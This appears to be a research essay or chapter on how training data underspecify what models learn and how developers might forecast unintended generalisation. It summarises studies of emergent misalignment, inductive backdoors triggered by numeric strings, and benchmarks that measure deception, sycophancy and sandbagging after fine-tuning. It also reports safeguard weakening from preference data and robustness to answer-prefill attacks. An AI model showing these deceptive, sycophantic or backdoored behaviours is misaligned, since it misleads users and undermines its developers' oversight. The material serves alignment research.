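*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a model has learned a whole theory of its subject. Comparing two features gives little evidence of this. The tester first states the theory as a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. In the board game Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board position.

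The tester then generates many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for instance by giving each position a 0 or a 1 at random. For each dataset, the tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model and records its predictions on other inputs. The theory allows many ways to extend a small dataset, so the tester looks at how the predictions group the inputs instead of marking each one right or wrong. If the model extrapolates in line with the theory, inputs in the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs in different states should often get different ones. The tester measures both, because a model that predicted 1 for everything would do perfectly on same-state inputs.

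Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it separately on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the model made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

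They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, then searched for a formula that reproduced its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true state. The model's near-perfect orbit predictions therefore didn't show how it would predict forces.

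The probe is good for rejecting a hypothesis about a learner's bias, but it can't supply a better one. Vafa and colleagues guessed that their Othello models were grouping together different positions that allow the same legal moves, and the predictions supported this, but they had to think of that grouping before the probe could test it. Still, the scores are useful in practice, since the Othello models that did better on the probe also did better at new tasks that depend on the board, such as working out which colour has more pieces.

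The same design works for traits such as honesty or a desire for power. In alignment research, a generalisation propensity evaluation trains a learner on a narrow signal that several kinds of behaviour would satisfy about equally well, then tests for the trait in a wider setting. In the standard example, emergent misalignment, the insecure code is the training signal and the unrelated questions are the test. With enough of these evaluations, researchers could describe what a learner does by default when the training data allow several behaviours, and measure whether a change to training, such as filtering the pretraining data, alters that default.

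### From a small trial to the full run

A trial is useful only if its result carries over to the run that produces the deployed model, which may differ in size, starting point, training method and data. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a training result survives such changes. They fine-tuned three language models towards each of 24 traits in turn and recorded how much all the other traits changed. A developer would want a trial to reveal some of these side effects, which they call spillover. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

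They then tested how well various trials predict the side effects of fine-tuning a model on 50 examples of the target trait. The figures are rank correlations, which are 1 if the trial puts the side effects in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

| Trial | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
| --- | --- |
| Same fine-tuning, on the other models | 0.71 |
| Examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 |
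| Written instruction to show the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned model | 0.16 |

Changing the model weakened the prediction less than changing the training method did. This was also true for reinforcement learning, where the best predictor of spillover was reinforcement learning on the other models, at 0.63. The last row counts against low-compute trials like those Si and colleagues ran, because for the instruction-tuned model, the effects of examples in the prompt barely predicted the effects of fine-tuning on such examples.

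Even a correlation of 0.71 explains only about half the variation in the rankings, so a trial on another model would get the broad pattern right and many of the details wrong. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so their figures mix real differences between models with differences caused by the random seed.

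Which solution a learner picks can depend on its starting point, even within the pretraining of a single model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints, or saved snapshots, of OLMo3, a language model whose developers publish all their data and intermediate checkpoints. One test uses an underspecified demonstration of 32 solved arithmetic problems, whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 62. The correct answer is 6, but continuing the sequence gives 33. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81 per cent of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

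Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in fine-tuning too. The same insecure-code fine-tuning made some checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, so a trial on one checkpoint could mispredict even the direction of the effect on another. They also gave two checkpoints the same further training and tested their robustness to attacks that write the opening of the model's answer for it. The earlier checkpoint scored 53 per cent and the later one 21 per cent.

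Behaviour also did not carry over reliably between similar tasks or between model sizes. When Wen and colleagues swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in two well-known collections of reviews, checkpoints' scores on the two collections had a correlation of only 0.43. The correlations were higher for larger models. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 stuck to the superficial pattern on some tasks where the larger version often did not, so a small model may be a poor substitute for a larger one in the same family.

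More encouragingly for trials, they found that a single further training step left a checkpoint's behaviour almost unchanged, even at a high learning rate, so the hops were not just jitter from one step to the next. A trial therefore seems worth running if it uses the exact checkpoint that the developer is going to fine-tune and the same training method. A trial that changes the checkpoint or the method is much weaker evidence.

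### Repeating the full run

The surest way to avoid the problem of carry-over is to repeat the full run. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for several systems of the time in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that many different solutions do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect it, the team retrained each system several times with small changes, such as a new random seed, and confirmed that the models did about equally well on ordinary test data. They then compared the models on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs built to expose a particular suspected failure.

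For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from the same pretrained checkpoint. The ordinary test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stress tests used corrupted versions of those photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

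| Network | ImageNet | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about 20 times as much. On ObjectNet, the spread was only about twice that on ordinary photographs for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) uses the phrase "orders of magnitude" for the corrupted photographs, which is generous given these figures. More important for a developer, a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

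Other systems behaved similarly. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more in accuracy when tested on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than they did on the ordinary test, although there were only 287 pictures from the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. On the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models had an accuracy between 0.960 and 0.965, but they differed far more in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

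### Counting disagreements

These comparisons needed labels and a suspicion about what might go wrong, but comparing the models' predictions with one another requires neither. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of object types that also appear in ObjectNet, and for 50.9 per cent of the photographs in ObjectNet itself. For BiT, the figures were 9.4 and 25.3 per cent.

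If every input has one right answer, then whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two models that disagree on a share d of inputs therefore have an average error rate of at least d/2. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, this lower bound is about 25 per cent. A developer who would accept an error rate of at most 10 per cent could have rejected the training set-up for use on such pictures without labelling any of them or knowing what the models had learned instead.

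Runs can disagree because a picture is hard, not only because the task is ambiguous. Copies of ResNet-50 disagree on many ordinary photographs too, so the rise from 24.5 to 50.9 per cent is better evidence of a gap in the specification than the 50.9 per cent alone.

Agreement between copies proves much less than disagreement. The true error of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet was about 74 per cent, three times the minimum that the disagreements guarantee. Two copies agreed on 49.1 per cent of the pictures, but a copy was right on only 25.9 per cent, so both gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2 per cent. The same calculation for BiT, the better network, gives at least 22.7 per cent. BiT had half as many disagreements but barely changed the guaranteed minimum of shared mistakes, so someone who counted only disagreements would have thought the problem half solved.

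Agreement among past runs also gives only limited evidence about the next one. Suppose 20 runs all give the same answer to some input, and let q be the chance that a new run would give a different one. The chance of 20 agreeing runs is (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.14. So after 20 agreeing runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of the next run differing is at most about 14 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 299 agreeing runs, the same number as for the random inputs in the previous section, except that each draw is now a complete training run.

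Agreement among even 299 runs would not reveal an error they all share. In the CoinRun experiments, all ten seeds produced agents that ran to the right-hand end of the level, which was not the intended task.

### Runs that share a starting point

The value of agreement between runs depends on what the developer changes between them. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. Growth of 10 per cent a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 equally well. In the standard model, about 6 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 30 per cent with the second.

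A program that fits β and D by gradient descent from the same starting guess will return the same pair every time, even if other pairs fit the data equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues varied the starting guess for D, they got a wide range of forecasts.

Language models can have a similar problem, and a result by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, helps explain why. They treat the starting model as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of behaving, and write wᵢ for the probability that the model follows policy i. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. Suppose policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, while the mixture as a whole earns an average of r̄. In their model, the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ then grows at the rate

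(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄).

This is positive as long as policy i starts ahead and some other policy earns less than r*. The reward doesn't distinguish i from j, yet training widens whatever lead the starting model gave i. Runs from the same starting model will therefore tend to favour the same policy, whether or not it is the intended one. The proof leaves out the randomness of real training and assumes that the policies never change, so it shows a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run.

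Whether repeated runs agree can depend heavily on where training starts. One medical imaging benchmark tests whether a network can recognise tumours in tissue images from hospitals not represented in the training data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final layer with six seeds. Accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the benchmark's creators had trained the whole network from scratch with ten seeds, results at new hospitals varied widely. Repeating only the last stage of training would have made the task look well specified.

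Developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually cannot repeat the pretraining. Their runs can still show whether the data are adequate for that starting model, because the definition of adequacy counts the starting model as part of the learner. But the runs will all share any preference that comes from pretraining, and the errors that result from it.

### Models trained to differ

If ordinary runs share a bias, developers can train models to differ from one another. Teney and colleagues train several models together on the same data and penalize any two that rely on the same parts of an input. They compute each model's input gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The penalty for a pair is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Used alone, this penalty tends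 to produce models that each depend on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the models sensitive to the kinds of variation that occur in natural images, which they estimate from unlabelled pictures.

One experiment compared ordinary training with training several models to differ from one another. It used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each picture predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training produced models that used only the handwritten digit. They were right 99.8 per cent of the time on test collages where only the digit was informative, and did no better than guessing where only one of the other pictures was. If the intended task had been to recognise the vehicle, repeated ordinary runs would have agreed on the wrong solution. When eight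 models were trained to differ and then fine-tuned, the best model for each picture scored 99.7, 90.9, 81.4 and 67.4 per cent, about as well as a model trained directly for that picture.

This makes the method better than ordinary repeats at finding gaps in the data. But a disagreement between models trained to differ shows only that the data allow two solutions, not that ordinary runs would ever reach both. If the person had meant the handwritten digit, the collages would have been adequate for the ordinary learner, and the disagreement would have been a false alarm. The method is best seen as a way to generate candidate solutions, which, according to the objection, nobody could have in advance.

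Choosing among the candidates still takes information from outside the training data. In the tumour task, the best of 12 models trained to differ from one another reached 81.6 per cent accuracy at the new hospitals, compared with 68.4 per cent for ordinary training. Accuracy at familiar hospitals did not show which model was best, but accuracy on a set of fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals did, and it had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on all the images.

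### From a disagreement to a question

We could ask the person who supplied the specification about any input on which models disagree. Active learning, in which the learner selects examples for a person to label, already automates part of this. For example, the image classifiers of Tamkin and colleagues selected the photographs they were least confident about.

For land birds and water birds, this raised accuracy by 11 percentage points over labelling the same number of random pictures, and most of the gain came from birds on the "wrong" background. The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks: 9 points for identifying animals in wildlife photographs, 2 points for spotting people in scenes where people usually appeared with buildings, and 1 point for predicting the star ratings of product reviews. Tamkin and colleagues think pretraining helps because it gives a model separate internal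 representations of, say, bird and background. A simple linear classifier separated the two much better using a pretrained network's internal features than an untrained network's.

However, a single model can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an old fable about a network meant to recognise tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. Such a network is least certain about medium brightness. If it showed its user patches of medium brightness, the puzzled user would correctly answer "no tank" each time, but the network would still mistake sunshine for tanks, concluding only that the sunshine must be very bright.

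The article argues that we need a way to notice when the examples fit more than one plausible idea, and to ask the person which one they meant. It suggests, among other things, blocking the concept the learner has already found and seeing whether it can learn a different one from the same data. The penalties that Teney and colleagues use do roughly that. A network that could not rely on brightness might find the tanks, and it would then disagree with the network that did rely on brightness about a picture of a tank under clouds. A user can answer a question about that picture without knowing about either network.

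A few well-chosen questions can rule out many candidates. Suppose four models have each learned to label the collages by a different part. If the handwritten digit and the house number in a collage indicate one label, and the clothing and the vehicle indicate the other, the models split two against two. The person's answer eliminates two of them, and a second collage that splits the remaining pair identifies the intended one. If each question halves the remaining candidates, k answers can pick one out of 2ᵏ. This assumes that the intended solution is among the candidates and that the person can tell the right answer from the input alone.

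The developer then adds the answers to the training data and has to repeat the runs, because the learner may still not reach the intended solution. GPT-3 kept using its preferred feature about half the time after Si and colleagues added examples that contradicted it.

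## Forecasting unintended behaviour from the training data

Trial runs show what a learner does with a dataset, but only after it has been trained. To forecast the result instead, a developer would examine the data and the starting model, predict what training would do, and correct the data before training began. Several groups have recently made forecasts that beat chance. Most of these forecasts cover only kinds of misbehaviour that someone listed in advance, and such a list would not have included the hardest known cases.

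### Archaic bird names

One of the hardest cases to forecast involves a tiny dataset that looks harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes through 208 examples. In each example, the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. The resulting model behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century even on subjects unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

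Other narrow datasets had similar effects. After training on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, the model behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. After training to name only Israeli dishes, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The team replicated some of the experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in Bayesian terms. Let D be the training data, and consider three candidate solutions: M, a modern assistant; H, a nineteenth-century persona on every subject; and N, a nineteenth-century persona on birds only. Suppose that M would give an archaic name one time in ten, while H and N always would. After 208 examples, the evidence favours H and N over M by a factor of 10²⁰⁸. But H and N fit the data equally well, so

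P(H | D) / P(N | D) = P(H) / P(N).

The 208 examples rule out the modern assistant but don't specify whether the old persona should extend beyond birds, so the learner's inductive bias determines whether it does. Betley and colleagues suggest that H is more probable before fine-tuning because GPT-4.1's pretraining included many texts with nineteenth-century speakers and none with a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds. They add that the narrow solution may be more complex in a way that fine-tuning penalises.

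They call this a "post hoc explanation" and distinguish it from being able to predict the result of training on a new dataset. The distinction matters because it would have been just as easy to explain why the model learned a rule confined to the training prompts. Every prompt was the same request for a bird species, so such a rule should have been easy to learn, as they point out. They offer no general theory of which narrow datasets have broad effects and think one may be difficult to find.

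What a model learns from a dataset can also depend on the random seed. In another experiment, the training prompts contained strings such as "57201609", in which the fifth and sixth digits meant that the model should act like the sixteenth US president. The model learned to do this for presidents who were missing from the training data, but only with some seeds, so even an excellent forecaster could have given only a probability for this dataset. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second epoch, with no corresponding change in the training loss.

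### A forecasting question with a checkable answer

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions to measure how well anyone can make such predictions. Answering each question means estimating the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would meaningfully increase a particular failure mode. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy (putting agreement with the user above accuracy) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

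Ten of the datasets teach a flaw in a single field. For example, one contains medical answers with invented statistics, and another business advice that praises bad ideas. An example entered these datasets only if a language model acting as a safety reviewer missed the flaw. Another six contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two real training collections, most with flawed examples mixed in.

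To get the correct answers, the team fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with one misaligned option out of four. In a question about sycophancy, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the plan. The model answers each question 20 times, and the score is the share of answers in which it chooses the misaligned option.

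A failure mode counts as having emerged only if the rise in this score passes two tests:

1. The rise is statistically significant. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each question's score before and after training, ranks the changes by size, and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05).
2. The average rise exceeds τ = μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets caused in the same model. K is set separately for each model, so that on average at most 5 per cent of harmless cases held back from the calculation exceed the threshold.

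The second test is needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy score by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3. The rise then has to exceed 1.1 points (0.2 + 3 × 0.3).

Emergence here means a detectable change for the worse, whether or not the resulting model is adequate. In 15 per cent of the emerged cases outside the harmless datasets, the score changed by less than one percentage point, which many developers would tolerate. Conversely, a model that chose the sycophantic answer a fifth of the time both before and after training would count as clean.

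### Four signals and a formula

The most successful forecaster in the study uses four signals, all available before anyone trains the target model on the data:

- α is the failure mode's base rate, the share of earlier fine-tuning runs in which it emerged.
- γ measures how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this particular failure mode. One language model searches the dataset, samples 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report. A second model uses the report to give a score from 0 to 100, and the forecaster averages five such scores.
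- B is the dataset's highest γ for any of the failure modes, and so measures its strongest push towards misbehaviour of any kind.
- b is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability p. With each signal expressed in standard deviations above or below its average, the fitted formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

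When all four signals are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. It rises to 48 per cent if γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, and falls to 2 per cent if both are one below. B and γ have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects well. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that a coherent push towards deception makes deception less likely, and leaving γ out barely changes the forecasts.

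The large weight on B fits the pattern of emergent misalignment. In Chen and colleagues' data, a dataset that caused one failure mode usually caused many, and B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes.

### Results on stronger models and unseen data

The team fitted the formula to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using only datasets left out of the fitting. This split imitates the position of a developer who has experience with older models and wants to train a new one on new data, although the same 16 failure modes were used for fitting and testing. The test set has 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode, and the failure emerged in 95 of them (22 per cent).

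The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | Information used | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | The four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The four signals, in its prompt | 0.785 |
| Three frontier models | 100 examples, plus results for weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
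| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 100 examples | 0.682 |
| 17 frontier models | 100 examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| The target model itself | 100 examples | 0.448 |

AUROC measures only how well a forecaster ranks the cases, so a forecaster can do well on it with badly wrong probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The logistic regression scored 0.134. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent, but always forecasting the true base rate of 22 per cent would score 0.173. The regression's error is a little under a quarter lower than that stronger baseline's. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same signals and ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of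 the base-rate forecast.

The third measure, balanced accuracy, is the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts on a version of the test in which half the failures emerged. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and the regression scored 69.7 per cent. Without the signals, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0 per cent.

The poor self-forecasts are evidence against models having special knowledge of how training would change them. This evidence is inconclusive, because the target models were weaker than the other forecasters and may just be worse at forecasting. Training can improve a model's forecasts, as it did for Inkling, whose AUROC was only 0.553 before it was fine-tuned on past outcomes. Developers could also train a model to predict its own generalisation. They would show it samples from a dataset, ask it an unrelated question, and train it to give the answer that a copy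 fine-tuned on that dataset had given. The difficulty is finding enough surprising examples to train on. An example in which training on bad career advice leads to bad financial advice wouldn't be surprising, because most people would guess that result.

The regression is better at assessing datasets than at predicting how a particular learner will respond to them. Only one of its signals, b, depends on the target model, and b has the smallest weight. Reading the data raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.800 among cases that share a failure mode, but brought essentially no improvement among cases that share a dataset. Yet Chen and colleagues attributed 33 per cent of the variation in whether failures emerged to the dataset, 19 per cent to the model, and as much as 40 per cent to particular pairings of the two, although that last figure includes noise. Forecasts based mostly on the data would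 have given similar probabilities for all the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, even though the same insecure code affected them very differently.

### What a clean forecast is worth

Suppose a forecast detects 70 per cent of the failures that would emerge and correctly clears 70 per cent of the cases in which none would. This is an assumption, but it is roughly in line with the balanced accuracy. Of 1,000 cases with a 22 per cent base rate, 220 would lead to a failure, and the forecast would miss 66 of them. It would also clear 546 of the 780 harmless cases. The risk after a clean forecast is therefore

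66 / (66 + 546) ≈ 11 per cent.

From a baseline of 22 per cent, a clean forecast halves the risk to 11 per cent. A warning raises the risk to about 40 per cent, so most warnings would be false alarms. The forecast would have to detect about 97.5 per cent of failures, with the same rate of false alarms, for a clean result to lower the risk to 1 per cent.

The benchmark's base rate is also unlikely to match a developer's, because Chen and colleagues deliberately put flaws into most of the datasets. If only 2 per cent of cases led to a failure, a clean forecast would lower the risk to 0.9 per cent, and a warning would raise it only to 4.5 per cent. Few developers would discard a dataset because of such a warning, but they might well do a trial run.

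These figures apply to multiple-choice answers, and it is unclear how far they carry over to open conversation. Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and then fine-tuned four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, this slightly reduced the misalignment that training added in all four, but for GPT-4.1, deleting 244 examples at random worked better.

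They then examined GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target and another scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most concerning. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. This is weak evidence against the forecasts, since UltraChat contained hardly any misalignment to remove. When the team mixed in 10 per cent sycophantic examples, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26 per cent in one model and 59 per cent in another, though they again measured this with multiple-choice questions.

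All the results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Nobody has shown that the same signals would work for reinforcement learning or for a much larger dataset. There is some reason for doubt, because Hunter and colleagues found that changing the training method altered side effects more than changing the model did.

### Predictions from a model's activations

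A forecaster that reads the text of a dataset can miss patterns that have no visible meaning. Activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, may still reflect them. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on datasets that make a model favour something, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, without appearing to mention it. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o, when asked to look for the bias, found it in these datasets.

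Their method runs the untrained model on each training example and records its activations at the last token. The average of these over the dataset, h, serves as a summary of the data. When the untrained model answers a test question, the method replaces its activations a with

a + c·h,

where c sets the strength of the push. The model's answers then serve as a forecast of what it would output after training. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in per cent.

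| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but would have led a developer to expect a mild preference instead of a near-certain answer, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that the method reliably captures the direction and size of the change. They also tried values of c from 0 to 8 and reported the best result for each case. A developer who didn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose c that way, and the choice affects the forecast. With a summary of only four Reagan examples, the forecast was 17.6 per cent at c = 2 and zero at c = 3, where the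 push was strong enough to make the output incoherent.

The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the panda data took only 42 minutes on one graphics processor, so at this scale a developer could train the model and check its behaviour directly. The time saved would matter for much larger runs, but nobody has yet tested the forecasts on those.

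Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make one from a written description of a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model generates text strengthens the trait.

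To make a forecast, developers measure how far a training example's activations lie from the untrained model's own along this direction. An example with a large difference is likely to shift the model's persona. According to the textbook, this method catches problems that language models miss when they filter data by its content. Persona vectors may also explain why narrow data can have broad effects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence that adjusting a persona vector reduces training loss faster than learning a narrow behaviour does. This would fit the bird-name result if GPT-4.1 already had something like a nineteenth-century persona.

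How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the starting model's training history. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines models trained to show a behaviour after a prefix, which is text that sets up a persona, and measures how widely the behaviour spreads beyond that prefix. When an earlier stage of training had changed the model's default persona, behaviours taught later spread further, even if the two stages taught different behaviours. The earlier stage also moved the persona vectors for the prefixes closer to the default persona's vector. Developers can measure the distance between these vectors before they fine-tune, so it could supply some of the information about the learner that Chen and colleagues' forecaster lacks.

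Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict which prompts would bring out the misbehaviour. They recorded a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answer to each prompt would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in harmlessness among prompts not used to fit the predictor.

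A developer could not yet make this forecast before training, because the team fitted the predictor to scores from models they had already fine-tuned. But the result does show that the starting model contains information about where misbehaviour will appear. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training data matter too. Different flawed datasets produce clearly different scores on at least some prompts, which would not happen if the starting model alone determined the scores.

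### Forecasts without a list of failures

All these methods require somebody to name the behaviour first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, avoid this requirement for preference data, in which each prompt has one answer a judge chose and one the judge rejected. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They search for features that are more common in either the chosen or the rejected answers, and rank them for a person to inspect.

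A standard result about preference training explains why this should work. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for this objective gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose the judge's choices amount to an extra reward of 0.1 for including web links, and β is also 0.1. Training then makes an answer with links e (about 2.7) times as likely as before, relative to an equally good answer without them, whether or not anyone wanted links. The model may therefore learn any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

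Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. When they ranked features across the whole dataset, the forecasts explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much the features changed in the model's answers (R² = 0.9). When they looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, the forecasts explained 58 per cent. Some of these kinds of prompt made up about 0.1 per cent of the data.

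The search also found problems that nobody had planted as a test. Some of Dolci's chosen answers comply with unsafe requests, so the team predicted that training would weaken the model's safeguards, and standard tests confirmed it. The same weakening occurred in four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Other clusters of examples suggested that training would increase flattery of users' physics theories and invented links on sensitive subjects, and it did.

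This is the best evidence here against the premise that a tester must already know the unintended solution. The person inspecting the list only has to recognise a bad behaviour, which is much easier than thinking of it. However, the 90 per cent figure comes from prompts in Dolci, so it measures how well the method predicts behaviour on inputs like the training data. The safety tests used prompts from outside Dolci, but they confirmed a behaviour that the chosen answers had plainly rewarded.

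Earlier training can also make such a forecast wrong. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but the model still tended to produce more of it after training. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage, which anyone examining only the preference data would have missed. They suggest that other preference examples amplified what the model had already learned.

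### How far the forecasts answer the objection

The forecasts are good evidence against the objection's premise that only the check itself could reveal which unintended solution the learner will reach. Chen and colleagues predicted the behaviour of stronger models from experience with weaker ones, on new datasets, well above chance and without training the stronger models on those datasets. But the forecasts leave too much uncertainty to replace a test of the trained model, so for now they are best used to decide which datasets deserve a trial run or a closer look.

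They help much less with failures that nobody has thought of. Estimating the base rate α requires past runs in which somebody measured the failure mode, and without α the regression's AUROC falls to 0.655. Chen and colleagues propose using the signal B to predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment of any kind, and testing this on failure modes withheld from the fitting. That would be a fairer test of the objection, but they haven't run it.

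Even a forecaster that passed that test might overlook the bird names. An archaic bird name is neither deceptive nor sycophantic, and the claim that the United States has 38 states matches none of the 16 failure modes except, loosely, hallucination. Bhalla and colleagues' method might have reported that the answers contained old-fashioned names, but anyone could see that by reading them. The hard part was guessing that the change would spread to history and technology. Someone who guessed this could have fine-tuned a copy of the model on the 208 examples and asked it what year it was.

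## Stress tests aimed at suspected unintended solutions

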